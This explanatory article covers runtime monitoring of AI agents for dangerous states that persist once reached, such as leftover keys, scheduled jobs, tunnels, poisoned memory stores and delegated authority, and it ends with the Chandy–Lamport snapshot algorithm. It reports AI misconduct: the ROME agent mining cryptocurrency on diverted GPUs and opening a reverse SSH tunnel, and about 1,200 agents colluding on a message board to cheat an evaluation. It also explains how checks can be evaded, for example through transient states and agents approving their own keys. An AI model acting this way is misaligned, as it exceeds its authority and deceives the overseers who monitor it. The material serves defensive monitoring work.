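# Runtime monitoring of deployed AI agents for dangerous states that persist once reached

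## What a persistent dangerous state is, and two ways to look for one

Runtime monitoring means observing a system while it runs, as distinct from testing it before release. For AI agents, this includes monitoring the text a model writes, the tools it calls and the money it spends. A narrower part of runtime monitoring concerns conditions that an agent creates in the computer systems around it and that remain after the agent has finished or shut down. Examples include an extra administrator account, a program the agent scheduled to run every night, and a login that nobody approved. These may do no harm on the day they appear, but the same agent in a later session, or an outsider who finds them, could use them to cause harm.

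An agent here is a language model in a loop. The model receives a task and requests a tool action, such as running a command, editing a file or querying a service. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, then the model makes its next request, and so on until the task ends. The agent also has a memory, which carries notes from one step or session to the next, and credentials, which are the passwords, tokens and keys that give it access to other services. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on validating such systems and explains why tests before release are not enough. The same starting point can lead to different sequences of actions, and behaviour can drift as the memory, the software and the workflow change. Only 14 of the papers dealt mainly with whether validation holds up over time, while 105 dealt mainly with behaviour.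 That is a large imbalance, though a single reviewer screened the papers and the counts measure the quantity of research rather than its quality.

How far the loop can reach depends on its credentials. A coding agent on a programmer's own laptop has the programmer's access permissions (*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, 2026), so it can use any login stored there. Other agents reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88% need credentials, 53% rely on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth, a protocol for issuing tokens of limited scope. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, found that the literature mostly treats credentials as configuration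 to set up once and offers almost nothing on retiring a token once it is no longer needed.

### Events and states

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a software bug that makes a nightly export of customer records fail. The agent works under a developer's login in the company's cloud account. At 14:07, it gets a new access key from the cloud provider so that it can run the export script itself. The key is a pair of codes that lets any program holding them use the account. The agent finds the fault, corrects two lines, runs the tests, and at 14:30 correctly reports that the bug is fixed. The access key still works after the agent has finished the task.

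The agent need not have had bad intent, since creating the key may have been the shortest way to a passing test. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a coding agent is legitimately given access for one part of a task and can still use it after that part has ended. In the bug-fixing case, the agent created the access itself. To tell the two apart, an operator needs an authorised list, which records the accounts, keys, jobs and budgets the agent is meant to have. The acquisition is the moment when the agent comes to hold something that isn't on the list, here 14:07. The list must also cover the developer's own keys, because *Agent Authenticator* found several documented incidents in which services couldn't distinguish an agent's actions from those of its human. This weakness is common, so the new key may well appear under the developer's name in the provider's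 records.

An event, such as a provider issuing a key, happens at a moment, while a state, such as the key being valid, lasts for some time. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formalizes how events change states. Let s be the state of the agent's surroundings (which accounts exist, which keys work) and t a tool call. A function Δ gives the state that follows the call, s′ = Δ(s, t), and a rule Π sorts states into those to allow and those to block. The monitor computes s′ before the call runs and applies Π to the result. Where this works, it is better than any alarm because the key is never created. But it depends on every call that can change the state passing through the monitor. Detection assumes that some call has already got through and that the operator must find what it left behind.

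Leaked secrets show why the distinction matters in practice. According to a survey that *Agent Authenticator* cites, public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub contained 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117, about one in eleven, were valid. Nobody can undo any of the 24,008 leaks, but only the valid secrets still gave access to anything. Similarly, after an administrator deletes a key, its codes may remain unchanged in the agent's transcript even though they no longer give access to anything. To learn whether the state still holds, the operator has to ask the provider.

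### Stable, persistent and transient

In *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), Chandy and Lamport gave the strict form of persistence for programs spread over several computers. They called a property of the whole system stable if, whenever it holds in one state, it also holds in every state the system can reach from there. Their examples were that a computation has terminated, that a system is deadlocked (its parts wait for one another, so none can proceed), and that all the tokens in a token ring have disappeared.

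By this definition, "the key is valid" is not a stable property, because from the state at 14:30 the system can reach one in which an administrator has deleted the key. Chandy and Lamport had the same difficulty with deadlock, which is not strictly stable if something can break it and let the computation resume. They changed the statement to "the k-th phase of the computation has terminated", which remains true whatever happens in phase k + 1. Similarly, "the provider has issued key number k" stays true for good, provided that the system keeps a record of it that nobody can erase. But this statement is about the past, and an operator who suspects an intruder in the account wants to know who can get in now.

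Most real cases fit a weaker notion. A persistent state is a condition of the system that, once reached, survives every event except those on a short list that remove it. For the key, that list would include its deletion, its deactivation and the closure of the account. From the key's acquisition until the first of these events, its validity behaves just like a stable property. AWS's *securing access keys* states that long-term access keys "remain valid until you manually revoke them", so a key that nobody knows about can stay valid indefinitely.

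Temporary credentials expire. Those that AWS issues last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, depending on how the user obtained them. Shorter lifetimes limit the damage, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, lists short-lived credentials among the controls that the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face gives reason to use. Shorter lifetimes also make the state harder to catch. A state is transient if it can begin and end between two checks, so whether it is transient depends on how often the checks run as well as how long the state lasts. With hourly checks, a 15-minute credential is transient and a 36-hour credential is not.

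The agent itself may remove the dangerous state. If it deletes its key at 14:25, whether to clean up or to hide the key, a state that could have lasted for years has lasted 18 minutes, and an hourly check will miss it. Operators sometimes restore an agent to an earlier saved point after a crash, but this does not delete the key. *Always-On Agents* reports that the restored agent regenerates its requests in a slightly different form, and outside services treat them as new. An agent restored to a point saved at 14:05 could therefore request a second key, and the company would have two to find.

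A dangerous state that persists is easier to detect because each new check is another chance to find it. Suppose each check of the key list has only an 80% chance of exposing the extra key, because the provider's service sometimes times out or a tired reviewer dismisses the alarm. If these failures are independent, the chance that three checks in a row all miss the key is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the key existed for only one check, the chance of missing it would be 20%, and if it appeared and disappeared between checks, the chance would be 100%. Repeating the check doesn't help if it fails for the same reason each time, as it would if it never read the account that holds the key.

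### Snapshot checks and continuous monitors

A snapshot check reads what exists at one moment and repeats the reading at intervals. For the bug-fixing agent, a small program might request the list of valid keys from the cloud provider every hour, on the hour, and raise an alarm for any key that is not on the authorised list. At 15:00 it finds one such key, 53 minutes after the agent acquired it. This time from the acquisition to the first correct alarm is the detection delay. The program needs no information about how or when the key was created, so it would find one that an agent created last year just as readily. If the operator has to read several systems, the readings come from slightly different moments. Chandy and Lamport devised a method of recording such readings so that they still form a meaningful whole.

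A continuous monitor receives each relevant event as it happens and updates its verdict. Here it would follow the provider's log of keys created, deactivated and deleted, and keep a current set of keys that are valid but unauthorised. When the log delivers the 14:07 entry, the monitor adds the new key to the set and raises the alarm. If the agent deletes the key at 14:25, the monitor removes it from the set, but the operator still learns that the agent held unapproved access for 18 minutes, which the hourly check would miss. However, the monitor infers its verdict from events, so if the 14:07 entry never arrives, the set will be wrong and may stay wrong, whereas the snapshot check starts afresh every hour.

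Commercial tools offer both. AWS Config, a service that tests cloud resources against rules, can evaluate a rule at a fixed interval (AWS's documentation gives the example of every 24 hours), whenever a resource the rule covers changes, or both, which AWS calls "hybrid". If an operator chose only the 24-hour setting, the agent's key could keep working for most of a day before the first evaluation.

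Official guidance uses "continuous" in a looser sense. The standard guide for US federal agencies is *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* by Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues (2011), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as SP 800-137. It defines continuous monitoring as "maintaining ongoing awareness" of security, vulnerabilities and threats to support decisions about risk. A footnote explains that "continuous" means assessing controls and risks often enough to support such decisions, and adds: "Data collection, no matter how frequent, is performed at discrete intervals." NIST's glossary gives the same explanation in its entry for *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)*. On this reading, an hourly snapshot check is continuous monitoring, and so is a daily one if the risk permits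 it.

The footnote is right that data arrive in batches, but it does not separate collecting a complete log from checking the current state, which matters for transient states. A monitor that collects a complete log every five minutes gets every event, at most a few minutes late. If it only reads the list of valid keys every five minutes, it misses any key that appeared and vanished between readings. Both methods meet NIST's definition, so an operator that says it practises continuous monitoring could still miss a key that existed from 14:07 to 14:10.

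### Monitoring without the agent's word for it

Guidance written for agents is much newer. In May 2026, Singapore convened its second international scientific exchange on AI safety. The resulting consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under one of these, runtime assurance, an agent's accumulated state and actions should continue to satisfy the properties validated before deployment, even as its inputs and surroundings change.

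The contributors divide the work. Developers are to protect the agent's memory and skills against poisoning (the planting of false or malicious content), validate new information before it enters long-term memory, and create checkpoints for rollback. The deploying organisation is to isolate the agent's sessions from one another and set the thresholds at which someone intervenes. Cloud platforms are to provide an isolated environment and clear it when the session ends. All of them share responsibility for ensuring that continuous monitoring and drift detection run independently of the agent and do not rely on its own reports. The developer, the platform or a separate party may operate the monitor.

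The bug-fixing agent shows why a monitor should be independent of the agent it watches, even when nobody is lying. The agent's 14:30 report was accurate but left out the key, so a monitor working from such reports would have found nothing. A monitor that uses its own credential to read the key list from the provider does not depend on what the agent reports. Independence matters even more under deliberate attack because, as *Agent Authenticator* observes, content that subverts the agent can also subvert safeguards that run inside the process they are meant to constrain. Some information can still be shared with the agent. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, the agent may need to know its permitted tools and the rules for escalating or aborting a task, but it should not be able to alter the audit records or the credentials that enforce the rules.

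The Singapore principle only partly covers persistent states, because most of its specific measures concern what the agent carries within itself. Clearing the session at 14:31 would erase the agent's notes and working files but not the access key, which exists at the cloud provider and remains valid for anyone who has copied the codes. A neighbouring principle, on traceable identity, comes closer by calling for time-limited credentials and making the deploying organisation responsible for managing them over their whole life. But the Singapore document leaves the retirement of agents to future work, including revoking credentials, terminating background tasks and releasing cloud resources. An operator who wants to check today that an agent has left nothing behind has to draw up their own list of places to look.

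## Listing the dangerous states and writing a test for each

"The agent has gained too much" is too vague for a program to check, so an operator has to replace it with specific tests, such as whether the cloud account contains a key that is missing from the authorised list or whether a task has exceeded its $1,500 budget. For each kind of state, the operator has to decide what to compare, where to read the data, what ends the state, and who may approve the state.

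Research on attacks against agents already identifies most of the places to look. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of such attacks, lists where each type of compromise persists: in an access token, the agent's memory, a search index, its working files, the network of agents it talks to, or the channel that delivers software updates. The same places matter when an agent leaves something behind during legitimate work, because a leftover token gives the same access whoever created it. For testing, what persists can be grouped into four classes: credentials, footholds (things left in a system that let the agent act there again), data or instructions stored where a later session or another agent will read them, and authority passed to other agents.

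A fifth class is resources, which include computing power, money and quota (the amount of a service that an account may use). An open-ended claim on a paid service belongs on an operator's list because it lasts until someone closes it. Dehghantanha, however, treats running up a victim's bill as a harm that an attack causes, not as something that persists.

### Comparing what exists with what someone approved

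If E is the set of things that exist and L is the authorised list, the alarm goes off whenever E \ L (everything in E that is not in L) contains anything. In the bug-fixing example, suppose the provider reports three valid keys, K1, K2 and K3, and the authorised list contains only K1 and K2. Then E \ L contains K3, the key from 14:07, and the alarm goes off.

The test compares every field that the provider reports, not just the item's name, because an approved item can gain permissions. If a person approved K2 for reading one folder and it can now write to all of them, a test that compares only names would still pass, even though the agent has more access than the person approved. Each entry on the list should therefore record the item's owner, permissions, expiry date and task, and who approved it.

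The opposite difference, L \ E, contains what should exist but does not, such as a safeguard that has been removed. A missing line in a configuration file can be as dangerous as an extra key, and it persists in the same way. For example, npm, a tool that installs JavaScript packages, has a setting that makes it ignore any package version published in the last few days, which keeps out releases that an attacker has only just tampered with. Elastic Security Labs (2026) built a check that copies npm's configuration files every six hours and looks for the removal of that setting.

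The operator needs a list because nothing about K3 itself marks it as dangerous. It has the same format as K1 and K2, came from a legitimate login, and may allow the same actions. A test for unusual behaviour could detect K3 only after someone used it in a strange way, whereas comparing the keys with the list detects it while it is idle.

Drawing up the list is harder than running the comparison. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, cites a recommendation by the Non-Human Identity Management Group that every identity an organisation issues should have an owner of record and an entry in an authoritative registry. Few organisations already do this. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), service accounts, keys, tokens and agents outnumber people many times over, and organisations create them outside the process that tracks staff who join,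 move and leave. The first comparison will probably raise many alarms about old accounts that nobody remembers. It is safer to add an item to the list only when a named person claims it and can explain what it is for. Copying everything that exists into the list would silence the alarms, but it would also approve whatever an agent had already left behind.

### Borrowed and shared identities

The comparison also assumes that the operator knows whose key it is. Often the operator does not, because users share their own passwords, keys, tokens and session cookies with agents, whose actions then appear under the user's name. OpenID Foundation (2026) describes this practice as widespread across industries.

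A test that compares the agent's access with the user's entry in the authorised list can miss excess access, because that entry is usually much broader than any task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub. If a user logs in with an older type of personal token that covers repositories, the agent gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and can use them in every repository open to that user. The user is allowed to do all of this, so the test passes even though the agent was asked only to fix one bug in one repository.

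An agent that is logged in as the developer can also approve its own acquisitions if the developer is allowed to add keys to the authorised list. The agent could create a key and then add it to the list, and every later check would pass. The list therefore needs to be behind a login that no agent can use.

When agents share credentials, a test cannot show which of them acted. Suppose three agents use the same key, and only the reporting agent is meant to create scheduled jobs. The entry for the key has to permit scheduled jobs, so the test also passes when one of the others creates one. If the test fails for another reason, the operator cannot tell which agent to stop, and revoking the key stops all three.

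One actor may also use several identities. Elastic Security Labs' *Threat Command* summarises an intrusion in which an outside attacker's AI system spent 16 days in four AWS accounts using eight identities, and each of six detection rules caught only part of it. An operator who tests each identity separately may find eight small discrepancies without seeing that they add up to a large one, so the operator also needs to combine the results by task or suspected actor.

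The usual remedy is to give every agent its own identity. NIST's *Back to the Future* recommends unique identifiers, credentials and permissions for each agent, tied to the person or system that operates it. *AI Identity* describes credentials that name both the agent and its owner, so that each action can be traced to a person. *Agent Authenticator* goes further and proposes that a person sign a limited mandate for the agent, and that the records link each action to the credential and the person who authorised it.

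No settled standard covers all of this yet. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and how to link an agent's actions to human authorisation. NIST now considers existing protocols such as OAuth sufficient for many uses inside companies, but it is less confident about consumer agents, because a company has little control over an agent that its customer brings.

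### Credentials

A check of credentials has to cover every service that issues them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that a single agent may hold credentials for a customer database, email, cloud infrastructure and payments. An operator who checks only the cloud provider's list covers one of these four. Each service also keeps its own record of delegated grants, the permissions by which a user lets an application act on their account, and these can remain valid after a password change. The check also has to include individual machines, because a server that allows logins over SSH, the standard protocol for controlling a remote machine, keeps a file of the keys it accepts, and anyone who adds a key to that file can log in again later.

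A case at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows why these lists are necessary and why they are not enough, although an outside attacker rather than an agent acquired the access. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server in March 2026. The researcher had deliberately put the server on the public internet behind a Google login, but a flaw in the app, which an AI had largely written, silently switched the login off. The server stayed open for several days. The attacker asked an agent for its model-provider key and got it. Such a key gives access to an AI company's models and charges the use to an account. The attacker also added an SSH key to the server and used the stolen provider key for three weeks.

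An authorised list could have exposed the SSH key, because it was new, but only if someone had checked the server, which was a personal one outside METR's infrastructure. The provider key would have passed the comparison every day for three weeks, because it was METR's own key and belonged on the list. The only change was that another person had a copy. As NIST points out, a static key does not prove who is using it, so any person or program that obtains the key can call the service.

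Copies of a key are common even without theft. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), another survey, found that many agent frameworks guide developers to store keys as unencrypted environment variables, which are settings that programs on the machine can read. The provider lists one key however many programs have a copy. A credential test therefore needs a second part, which checks whether the agent's tasks explain how much the key is used and from where.

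Signing keys need a separate test. A service that signs login tokens accepts any token with a valid signature, so anyone who has the signing key can make new tokens without going through the service. This access is self-renewing, because the holder can make another token whenever the operator cancels one. Some of these tokens may not appear on any list. The test should therefore check who can read or use the signing key, and raise an alarm if anyone not on the authorised list can, even if no suspicious token has been found.

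### What "unbounded" means for resources

An operator can test for an unbounded claim on resources in three ways. The cap test fails if the service itself enforces no limit on the account. The budget test adds up everything used since the task began. If uᵢ is the amount used in hour i, the total after n hours is Uₙ = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, and the test fails when Uₙ is greater than the budget B. The growth test fails when Uₙ > k × Eₙ, where Eₙ is the estimated amount that the task accounts for over those n hours and k is a margin for error in the estimate.

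For example, an agent cleans up old customer records from 09:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday. Its work costs $30 an hour, so the task accounts for $240 a day and $1,200 for the week. The operator sets a budget of $1,500, a growth margin of k = 2, and an ordinary alarm for any hour that costs more than $50. At 17:00 on Monday, the agent finishes for the day but leaves its processing job running. The job continues to cost $30 an hour, day and night.

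The hourly alarm never goes off because each night hour costs the same as a normal working hour. But by 17:00 on Friday, 104 hours after the start, the total is $3,120, which is $1,920 more than the task should have cost.

If the account has no enforced limit, the cap test fails before the agent starts work. The growth test fails at 02:00 on Tuesday, when the total reaches $510 but the task accounts for only $240 of it. The budget test fails at 12:00 on Wednesday, when the total reaches $1,530. The agent left the job running at 17:00 on Monday, so the detection delay is 9 hours for the growth test and 43 hours for the budget test.

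A smaller leak is harder to find. If the leftover job cost only $5 an hour outside working hours, total spending would never exceed 1.54 times the amount the task explains, even after the weekend, so the growth test would pass all week. The budget test would fail at 17:00 on Friday, with a total of $1,520. At $2 an hour, the total would reach only $1,456 by 09:00 the next Monday, so the budget test would pass too. If the count restarted from zero at that time each week, the job could run for years. The operator would then have to find it by listing the running jobs and asking who approved them.

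The METR theft was far larger. METR values the stolen use at about $600,000, or an average of roughly $1,200 an hour over three weeks, although the model developer had given it the credits for free. METR's evaluations regularly use large volumes of model output and produce many spurious errors, so staff were used to both. Its usage dashboard did not show every user the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding rate limits. Because METR was not paying, spending had no natural limit, and at the time METR had no way to set one on keys of this kind.

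The cap test would therefore have failed on the first day, and METR could not have fixed it. METR would still have learned from the failure that it had to rely on other tests. It could have set a budget at list prices even though the credits were free. In the end, METR's staff did the growth test by hand when they recognised that a large increase in model use was not part of any evaluation. METR has since added spending alerts to keys where possible.

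Other organisations have reason to do the same. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google's threat researchers found a server holding more than 23,800 secrets, including keys for AI services. They also found that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026. A thief who uses such an account appears in its records as the legitimate holder, so the victim is blamed and billed for the thief's activity.

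An agent can also take resources without any outside attacker. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an open-source agent trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a misconfiguration or a break-in.

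The violations recurred at irregular times. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs showed the agent starting the actions that led to the traffic. The agent had diverted GPUs, the processors used for training, to mining, which was neither requested nor needed for any task.

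This is the developers' own account and concerns training, not deployment. It gives no figures for how many GPUs the agent diverted or for how long. The evidence that the agent was responsible is still fairly strong, because the firewall's records matched the model's over several runs. A cap on rented GPUs might not have exposed the mining, since the agent used capacity the team had already set aside for training. A better test would compare the programs running on each GPU with the training jobs assigned to it.

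### Footholds

The ROME agent also opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. A reverse tunnel starts inside a protected network and lets someone outside send commands back through it, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections will not stop it. The tunnel normally closes when the program running it stops, but it provides lasting access if something on the machine, such as a scheduled job or a service, restarts that program.

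Elastic describes a case on a developer's Mac in which command shells running under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, opened a tunnel and installed a LaunchAgent, a file that makes the Mac start a program automatically. These actions look like an intruder's, but the program that started the shells was a trusted product that developers use all day. The developer might have wanted the tunnel to share a test page with a colleague. A test can determine this from a record of what someone approved, but not from the sequence of actions alone.

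The test lists every scheduled job, service, launch item, plugin, open tunnel and hook (a command the agent's software runs automatically at certain points), and raises an alarm for any that is not on the authorised list. It should also check each item's content against the approved version, since an agent could keep the name of an approved job but change the command it runs.

Most of this evidence exists only on the machine. Anthropic's Compliance API gives companies transcripts of their staff's Claude Code sessions, but according to The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026), the API does not cover local hooks, configuration files or the activity of other companies' models. An operator who reads only the transcripts may see the agent install a hook but will not learn whether the hook is still there.

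### Stored data and instructions

An agent may read files and notes that an earlier session or another agent wrote. If some of this text is malicious, the agent may follow it weeks after it was written. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, contrasts this with ordinary prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads and the effect usually ends with the session. A false entry in long-term memory stays until someone removes it. In a demonstration, Cisco altered a coding agent's memory, and the agent then advised a user to put a secret key directly into a source file that others could read, without giving a security warning.

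Files that should rarely change are easy to test. A program computes each file's hash, a short code that changes whenever the file does, and compares it with the hash of the approved version. This would work for an agent's standing instructions but not for a memory the agent is supposed to update every day. For such a memory, the authorised list has to include the permitted stores and the writers and sources permitted for them. The test raises an alarm if it finds an unlisted store or an entry from an unlisted writer or source. It will not catch a false entry from an approved source, so someone still has to review the content.

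Researchers at the security company Darktrace played the outside attacker in a laboratory demonstration of a related risk, described in Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant*. They first compromised a simulated developer's machine and took the credentials they found there. They then used a memory store, a collection of text files that agents on Anthropic's platform can read across sessions, to send instructions to a coding agent and collect its results. All the traffic went to the address the agent normally uses, so it looked like routine work. Darktrace found no vulnerability in the platform and had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

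The demonstration suggests a simple test for organisations that do not use memory stores. Help Net Security reports that anyone with a suitable key can still add a store to such an organisation's workspace. The organisation's authorised list of stores is empty, so any store should raise an alarm. Whether an operator can run this test depends on the platform. Darktrace's AI chief recommends asking which credentials can reach the store (on Anthropic's platform a standard API key can, but OAuth credentials cannot) and whether the customer can see when someone writes to it.

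Agents can create such stores themselves. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unapproved message board in July 2026 to help one another cheat in an evaluation. A test that checked only each agent's own memory would have missed the board.

### Authority passed to other agents

An agent can start other agents or ask existing ones for help. Suppose the bug-fixing agent starts a second agent to test the repaired export, and gives it permission to read customer records. A program can check that the first agent has every permission the second has. It can also check that the second agent's permission expires no later than the first's, and that the authorised list allows the first agent to pass it on. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a standard still in development, as one way to narrow authority as it passes from agent to agent.

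All these checks can pass even when the agents together can do too much. Suppose one agent can read customer records, another can send email outside the company, and neither can do both. If the email agent accepts requests from the first, the records can leave the company even though each agent has only approved permissions. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The test therefore has to combine an agent's permissions with those of every agent it can instruct, directly or through others, and compare the total with what the task needs.

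This calculation gives the worst case, because the email agent might refuse a suspicious request. Refusal is a weak safeguard if it depends only on the agent's prompt. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the SEAgent framework, which instead enforces the limits on the messages passing between agents. An operator who controls the channel carrying those messages can also collect evidence from it.

When an agent formally delegates authority, the service that issues the new token can record who gave what to whom. The service has nothing to record if the agent pastes its own key into a message, and the key looks the same whichever agent uses it, so the message may be the only evidence that the key was shared. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* reports that sharing secrets this way makes it difficult to keep permissions narrow or to trace who used them.

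### The tests in one table

Each row below assumes that the operator has an authorised list and has given each agent its own identity.

| Class | Raise an alarm if | Where to look | What ends the state | Who may approve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A key, account, grant or permission is not on the list; someone unlisted can use a signing key; no task explains a key's use | Every issuer's lists and usage logs; the SSH keys each machine accepts | Deletion, deactivation or expiry; for a signing key, replacing it and rejecting tokens signed with the old one | The owner of the account or system |
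| Resources | The account has no cap; total use exceeds the budget; use grows faster than the task explains; a running job is not on the list | Billing and quota records; the programs running on each machine | Stopping the job and closing or capping the claim that paid for it | The budget holder |
| Footholds | A job, service, launch item, plugin, hook or tunnel is not on the list or differs from its entry | The machine or service where the item runs | Removing the item and anything that would restore it | The person responsible for the machine or service |
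| Stored data and instructions | A store is not on the list; a fixed file differs from its approved version; an entry has an unlisted writer or source | The stores themselves and their records of writes | Deleting or correcting the text in every copy that agents read | The owner of the agents that read the store |
| Authority passed to other agents | The receiver has more permissions or more time than the giver; the agents' combined permissions exceed the task's needs | The token issuer's records; messages between agents | Revoking the grant and any further grants that came from it | The person whose authority the agent is using |

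The approver is a person in every row, but asking that person about each item as it appears would not work for long. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them, as some already do when attackers flood them with login prompts. It is better to approve a task's keys, jobs and spending before the agent starts, so that only exceptions require a decision. Approvals also need an end date. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends reviewing the access of accounts and agents on the same schedule as staff access. If nobody renews an approval at the review, the item is removed from the authorised list, and the next check raises an alarm if the item still exists.

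## Taking a snapshot that can be trusted

The test for unapproved items compares E, the set of things that exist, with the authorised list. No single service can supply all of E, so a scanning program has to read the cloud provider's key list, then the secret stores, then each machine. Because these systems keep changing during the scan, the combined result can describe a state that never existed at any one moment.

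Suppose a company keeps its passwords and tokens in two secret stores, A and B, and an agent has put an unapproved login token in A. At 15:00:00 a scan reads B and finds no token. The agent then has A move the token to B. A sends a copy at 15:00:08, the copy reaches B at 15:00:10, and A deletes the original at 15:00:20. At 15:00:30 the scan reads A and finds no token. Both readings were correct, but the scan missed the token even though at least one store held it the whole time.

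If the scan had read A at 15:00:00 and B at 15:00:30, it would have found the token in both, although by then only B held it. That mistake causes a few minutes of confusion, whereas the false all-clear leaves the token in place. Reading faster makes both mistakes rarer but doesn't rule them out. Chandy and Lamport compared the problem to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The sky is too wide for one picture, the photographers can't all shoot at the same instant, and the birds keep moving.

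### The Chandy–Lamport algorithm

Chandy and Lamport's 1985 algorithm applies to a set of processes (programs that each keep their own state) that send each other messages over one-way channels. The processes share no clock or memory, and each can record only its own state and the messages it sends and receives. A global state consists of every process's state plus the messages in transit on every channel. It has to include those messages because a token being sent from one process to another may not appear in either process's state.

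Chandy and Lamport show how a snapshot can go wrong, using a system in which two processes, p and q, pass a single token back and forth. If p is recorded before it sends the token to q and the channel is recorded while the token is in transit, the snapshot contains two tokens. If the channel is recorded before p sends the token and p is recorded afterward, the snapshot contains none. Let n be the number of messages p had sent along the channel when p was recorded, and n′ the number it had sent when the channel was recorded. The snapshot can be trusted only if n = n′. Likewise, the number of messages q had received along the channel must be the same when q was recorded as when the channel was recorded.

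The algorithm keeps these counts equal by means of a marker, a special message that has no effect on the system's ordinary work:

1. Any process can start. It records its own state and sends a marker on each outgoing channel before it sends anything else there.
2. When another process receives its first marker, it records its own state and records the channel that brought the marker as empty. It then sends a marker on each of its own outgoing channels before any further message.
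3. On every channel whose marker has not yet arrived, a process that has recorded its state also records each incoming message until the marker comes. These are the messages in transit.
4. Once a process has received a marker on every incoming channel, its part is complete, and it passes its records on to whoever assembles the picture.

In the example, B starts the snapshot at 15:00:00. It records that it has no token and sends a marker to A, which takes 30 seconds to arrive because the network is slow. The copy of the token reaches B at 15:00:10. B has already recorded its own state but has not yet received a marker from A, so it records the copy as in transit. At 15:00:30 A receives the marker, records that it has no token, and sends a marker back, which reaches B at 15:00:32 and completes the snapshot. The snapshot shows no token in A or B and one in transit from A to B, so the test raises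 an alarm.

If A had waited for B to confirm receipt before deleting its copy of the token, the confirmation would have followed B's marker on the same channel. A would have received the marker first and recorded the token before deleting it. This works only if channels deliver messages in the order sent, as the algorithm assumes.

The algorithm also assumes that every message arrives intact after a finite delay, that markers can reach every process from the one that starts, and that no process crashes before recording its state. According to *A cooperative partial snapshot algorithm for checkpoint-rollback recovery* (2021), it is correct only in a static system, where no node joins or leaves and no link appears or disappears. A cloud account in which containers start and stop all day is not static. The same paper describes later algorithms for changing systems, including one that follows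 the communication as it happens and needs no map of the network in advance. Finally, the algorithm relies on each process to report its own state accurately, and a process under an agent's control could report a false one.

### What the recorded state proves

The algorithm recorded a state that never occurred. The record shows the token only in transit, but A kept its token until 15:00:20 and B had the copy from 15:00:10. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) points out that the algorithm can't avoid this in general. Chandy and Lamport asked what use such a record could be, and answered with a theorem.

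Let S₀ be the real state when recording begins, S₁ the real state when it ends, and S* the recorded state. The theorem guarantees that the system could have gone from S₀ to S* and then to S₁, even if it actually took a different path.

The proof rearranges the events. Call an event "early" if the process in which it happens has not yet recorded its state, and "late" if it has. In the example, the real order was:

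- A sends the copy (early)
- B receives the copy (late)
- A deletes its token (early)

Whenever a late event comes directly before an early one, the proof swaps them. The two events must be in different processes, because a process has no early events after its late ones. The early event also can't be the receipt of a message sent in the late one, because that message would travel behind a marker and its recipient would already have recorded its state. The swap therefore changes nothing for either process. In this example, one swap gives an order in which A sends the copy, A deletes its token, and then B receives the copy. This order starts and ends in the same states as the real one, and the system is in S* just before B receives the copy.

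Let y be a stable property, meaning that it stays true once it is true. If y holds in S*, it also holds in S₁, because the system can get from S* to S₁ and no step can make y false. If y does not hold in S*, it did not hold in S₀, since otherwise it would have lasted until S*. Edsger Dijkstra proved both results separately in a September 1983 note, *The distributed snapshot of Chandy/Lamport/Misra*, as guarantees against false and missed detections. In *A Formal Proof of The Chandy--Lamport Distributed Snapshot Algorithm*, Fiedler and Traytel (2020) gave a formal proof of the algorithm and of its use for detecting stable properties.

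An alarm applies to the end of the scan, while a clean result applies only to the start. If the scan in the example had found nothing, the operator would know that there was no token at 15:00:00 but could not rule out one that the agent acquired at 15:00:05. A clean result should therefore carry the time the scan started, which may be several minutes before it finished if the scan covers many services.

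Both guarantees fail for transient states. "Store A holds the token" was true in S₀ but false in S*, so a transient state that is false in the recorded state may have been true at the start. "The token is in transit" was true in S* but false in S₁, so one that is true in the recorded state may be false at the end. "Neither store holds the token" was true in S* but never true during the real run.

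Most of the states an operator looks for are persistent but not strictly stable. Both of the theorem's guarantees still hold for such a state if no event removes it during the recording, because the rearranged path contains the same events as the real run. If someone revokes the token in those 32 seconds, the alarm may already be out of date, so the operator can read that one item again before acting on it.

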